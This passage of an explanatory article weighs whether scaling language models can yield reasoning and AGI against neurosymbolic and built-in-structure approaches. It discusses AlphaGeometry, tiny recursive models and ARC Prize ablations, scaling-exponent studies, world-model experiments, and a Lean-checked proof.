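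LeCun and Silver both rely on neural networks that learn, and neither wants to write rules of logic into them. Advocates of neurosymbolic systems, of whom Gary Marcus is the best known, by contrast want to join a neural network to explicit rules, search or a logic engine. Another advocate, the former DeepMind scientist Yuan Cao, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has holes. Cao argues that a trained model can only recombine what it has stored, so it needs a symbolic procedure to form new concepts.

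Cao's company says its system proposed a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. But when Transformer's reporter and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar. Scientists had published papers on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that the system's symbolic part was necessary.

Ziming Liu, who helped develop the theory that models learn skills one at a time, takes a position between these camps. In *Achieving AGI Intelligently*, he compares three ways to describe how planets move: listing every planet's position at every moment, using Kepler's ellipses, and using Newton's laws, which explain even more with fewer parameters. Liu thinks scaling resembles the list. He would build in "structure", by which he means something looser than symbols, such as the assumption that a complicated function is made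 up of simple ones. But he has no doubt that scale alone could reach AGI if energy and data were unlimited. He objects to how much of both scaling uses, so a larger model that reasoned well would not refute him.

Ilya Sutskever takes the least specific position. He calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

### What other researchers expect

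Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He sees about a 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Although his view is more optimistic, he does not claim that scale alone is enough.

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76 percent of researchers said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 60 percent thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, 67 percent of them academics and 19 percent from companies.

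Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31 percent chose the one on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76 percent may not represent all 475. The question was about AGI, which requires much more than structured reasoning. "Current approaches" include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a respondent could think scaling them is likely to succeed without thinking scale alone is enough. The survey also came before the mathematical proofs of 2026.

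### A language model with a deduction engine

The best-known neurosymbolic result is AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues at Google described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). A deduction engine applies the rules of geometry to a diagram until nothing new follows. If it hasn't proved the theorem by then, a language model with about 150 million parameters adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

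Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can deduce that they have the same shape and that the two angles are equal.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Its deduction engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. GPT-4 solved none by itself and 15 when it suggested points to the engine. A small model trained for this one job therefore improved the engine's results much more than a large general model did. The engine also produced the training data, 100 million artificial problems with proofs, by deriving facts from random diagrams.

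General models soon did as well on a wider range of problems. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a deduction engine. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 and another specialized system had together scored 28, after people translated the problems into formal language. This fits the bitter lesson, since a more general method overtook one with built-in knowledge. But the general models also used reinforcement learning and a lot of inference compute, so scale alone did not replace the deduction engine.

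### Small networks that run in loops

Other researchers have put the structure inside the network. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes HRM, a network with only 27 million parameters. After training on about 1,000 examples of each kind of problem, it did well on hard Sudokus, mazes and ARC puzzles. Its design, inspired by the brain, pairs a fast module for details with a slow one for planning. An outer loop feeds the result back in for another round, up to 16 times.

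*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network. It keeps a current answer and a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad six times, revises the answer, and repeats. A version with 5 million parameters solved 87 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with HRM's 55 percent. DeepSeek R1, which has more than 100,000 times as many parameters, solved none.

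The loop was essential for Sudoku, because a 27-million-parameter network that answered in one pass also solved no puzzles. Similarly, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that looped models kept correcting mistakes over 16 steps, while an ordinary transformer still had more than 30 cells wrong at the end.

Doubling TRM's layers from two to four, with fewer loops to keep the compute similar, lowered its Sudoku score to 79.5 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network memorized its few training examples. As in Wang's experiments on knowledge graphs, this result comes from enlarging a model without giving it more data.

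TRM scored 45 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, higher than most language models at the time. The TRM paper won first prize in *ARC Prize 2025*'s paper awards. GPT-6.2 has since scored far higher on both tests.

### Where the puzzle scores came from

ARC Prize, which organizes the ARC tests, checked HRM on hidden puzzles and then changed its parts one at a time. HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Its developers had reported 41 percent on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the hierarchy mattered little. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar tests on a released version of TRM.

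| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most | ARC Prize |
| Train HRM with one round of refinement instead of none | Rises by 13 points | ARC Prize |
| Train HRM only on the puzzles used for evaluation | Falls from 41% to 31% | ARC Prize |
| Stop TRM after the first of its four steps | Falls from 40.5% to 38.25% | Roye-Azar and colleagues |
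| Use one TRM answer instead of a vote over 1,000 altered versions of the puzzle | Falls from 40% to 29.25% | Roye-Azar and colleagues |
| Give TRM the wrong puzzle label | Falls from 40% to zero | Roye-Azar and colleagues |

The last result arises because HRM and TRM use a puzzle's examples only in training, where they learn to associate the puzzle's label with a transformation. When they answer, they receive just the label and a new grid. A person or a language model instead infers the rule from the examples. The answers to the test grids are not in the training data, so the method isn't cheating, but neither network can attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on. A language model can, so the comparison of scores doesn't show that the small networks are better at working out unfamiliar rules.

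ARC Prize also found that refinement mattered more in training than in answering. Training with up to 16 rounds of refinement raised HRM's score by more than 15 points, even when the model answered in a single round. On ARC, refinement therefore seems to help the network learn, while on Sudoku it also contributes much to solving the puzzles.

Later work has removed more of the original design. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced TRM's separate answer and scratchpad with a single state that has fast-changing and slow-changing parts. With the same number of parameters and the same compute, their model beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and matched it on mazes. But Jolicoeur-Martineau had found that a plain single state lowered the score by 15.5 points, so the slow parts seem to matter. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also cites analyses that attribute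 HRM's gains to repetition instead of hierarchy.

Repeating a computation is a much weaker kind of built-in structure than a rule of logic. Networks that rely on this repetition are also narrow. They turn one grid into another and can give only one answer for each input. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes.

### Loops in language models, and logic in spheres

A looped transformer applies the same idea to language by running text through one block of layers several times, which adds sequential steps without adding parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Saunshi and colleagues that looped models do about as well on reasoning as ordinary models with the same number of steps, but much worse on memorization. Reasoning may therefore depend more on the number of steps,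 and memorization more on the number of parameters.

HRM-Text, a model with a billion parameters, cost about $1,500 to train. On reasoning benchmarks it competes with open models two to seven times its size. But it was trained on instructions paired with responses instead of ordinary text, so it isn't clear how much its loops contributed to these results.

Sphere Neural Networks, the alternative that Dong and colleagues favour, need no training data. They represent each term of a syllogism as a sphere. "All X are Y" puts sphere X inside sphere Y, and "no X are Y" keeps them apart. To test a conclusion, the network tries to arrange the spheres so that the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

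One example has the premises "some lawyers are presidents" and "no presidents are scientists", and the conclusion "some lawyers are not scientists". If the conclusion were false, the lawyers' sphere would lie inside the scientists' sphere. But the premises require the lawyers' sphere to overlap the presidents' sphere, which must lie outside the scientists' sphere. No arrangement of the spheres meets all these conditions, so the conclusion is valid.

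The method is reliable only because people worked out in advance how sentences correspond to shapes. It covers arguments with three terms and four kinds of sentence, which ordinary logic programs already handle easily. A language model makes mistakes on syllogisms, but it can also read a contract or write a proof about prime numbers. Nobody has shown that the sphere method can be extended to that range of problems.

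### Whether architecture changes the exponent

A design that halves the compute needed at every scale has a fixed advantage, while one that improves the exponent of the scaling law has an advantage that grows with compute. Liu's claim that structure is the more efficient route would be much stronger if structure improved the exponent.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures with up to 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer improved fastest as compute increased, although others sometimes beat it at a given size. The standard transformer's fitted slope was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the Universal Transformer, an early looped design, and 0.25 for the Performer, which uses a less compute-intensive form of attention. The standard transformer's loss measure fell by 8.4 percent from the medium-sized version to the large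 one, while the Performer's fell by 2.7 percent.

For several years, the results from Tay and colleagues were a good reason to avoid unusual designs. But the team trained every model for the same number of steps, which can favour some designs over others. Newer comparisons are less favourable to the transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modernized LSTM had lower loss than transformers for the same compute, across models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters.

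Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately and found that some changes improved the exponent. One was a "boundary operator", which rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of an early group, so that deep layers keep their influence. Another was adding layers partway through training. The table shows how many times as much compute a standard transformer needed to reach the same loss.

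| Change | At 10^18 operations | At 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, with further layers added during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

A run with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit performed slightly better than predicted. Reusing the standard transformer's settings for the boundary operator eliminated the operator's improvement in the exponent, so earlier studies may have missed such effects. Sharing weights between loops did not change the exponent on fresh text. But when training repeated the same 100 million tokens ten times, adding loops worked better than adding parameters, which could matter if text runs short.

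They project that the best design would cut compute by a factor of 2.7 for a run of 10^25 operations. Under the corrected Chinchilla exponent, using 2.7 times as much compute removes about 16 percent of the reducible loss. This gain is useful, but it isn't a new kind of ability, and nothing in the design encodes rules of inference.

The largest change in an exponent comes from outside language. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. A network without this symmetry built in had a compute exponent of 0.14, while the one with the most detailed built-in symmetry reached 0.40. Halving the error would take about 130 times the compute for the first network and less than 6 times for the second. Teaching the symmetry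 through an extra training objective did not improve the exponent, so the gain depended on building the symmetry into the architecture.

This is the best evidence that built-in structure can become more valuable with scale, contrary to the usual reading of the bitter lesson. Logic has a similar symmetry, since a valid argument stays valid when every term is consistently renamed. But physicists know the symmetry of molecules exactly, and it applies to every example. In ordinary text, replacing "Paris" with "drank" changes what is likely to come next, so a language model can't ignore what words mean. Nobody has shown a comparable gain from building logic into a language model.

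### Structure that nobody built in

If training can produce the right structure, there is less need to design it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's moves changed to match. The model had learned to represent the board because that helped it predict legal moves.

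For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through New York City. The models almost always suggested a legal turn. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same onward journeys, but the models often treated them differently. The map implied by their directions contained streets that don't exist and couldn't be built. When the team forced a model to make occasional detours, its directions led to the destination much less often.

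The studies tested different things. A model can hold information about the board without using it consistently, and Vafa's test measures that consistency. Training data also mattered. In Vafa's study, models trained on random routes had better maps than those trained on efficient ones, and an Othello model trained on random games passed tests that one trained on championship games failed. Random play reaches odd positions that experts avoid, so a model can't rely on common patterns. Saparov's transformers similarly needed enough long searches in their training data.

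This is evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model, but that even very accurate prediction doesn't guarantee one. Liu cites another study by Vafa and collaborators as evidence that transformers don't naturally learn Newton's mechanics. However, these experiments used small models in narrow settings, and they don't show whether larger models trained on more varied text would do better.

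LeCun proposes training for a world model directly, but that approach is at an early stage. The head of one company in the field told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They will also need far more data, so this alternative to scaling language models may itself depend on scale.

### Whether a proof checker counts as structure

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a language model working with Lean, whose kernel contains exact rules of logic. Whether this supports the neurosymbolic camp depends on whether the rules must be inside the network or can be elsewhere in the system. The system combined a neural network with symbols, as Marcus had recommended, but the rules were in a separate program, and a network can write Lean without any logic built into its layers. Liu calls this arrangement "extrinsic" structure. He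 expects the next advances to come from structure inside the model, but the proofs don't test that prediction.

Symbolic tools differ in how much they can do without a language model. AlphaGeometry's engine solved almost half of its problems alone. Lean's kernel only rejects invalid steps, although Lean also has programs that can fill in routine steps. Language models have won olympiad gold without a checker, but a checker gives readers a reason to trust a proof of 76,000 lines.

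Search is a weaker example of built-in structure because it needs no knowledge of the subject. A program can simply generate a thousand attempts and keep the best. Search is also one of Sutton's two general methods. If it counts as symbolic structure, then AlphaZero was neurosymbolic, and so is almost any language model that makes several attempts. The claim that AI needs symbols would then be true but rule out few approaches.

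Checking programs can also shape the network itself. What a model learns through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards stays in its weights after the checking program is removed, even though the program's logic was never part of the architecture.

A success that depends on these additions can't be credited to more pretraining alone, but it also doesn't show that a network needs symbols inside it. Researchers still disagree about how reliable a network can become where no checker exists, as in medical diagnosis or business planning.
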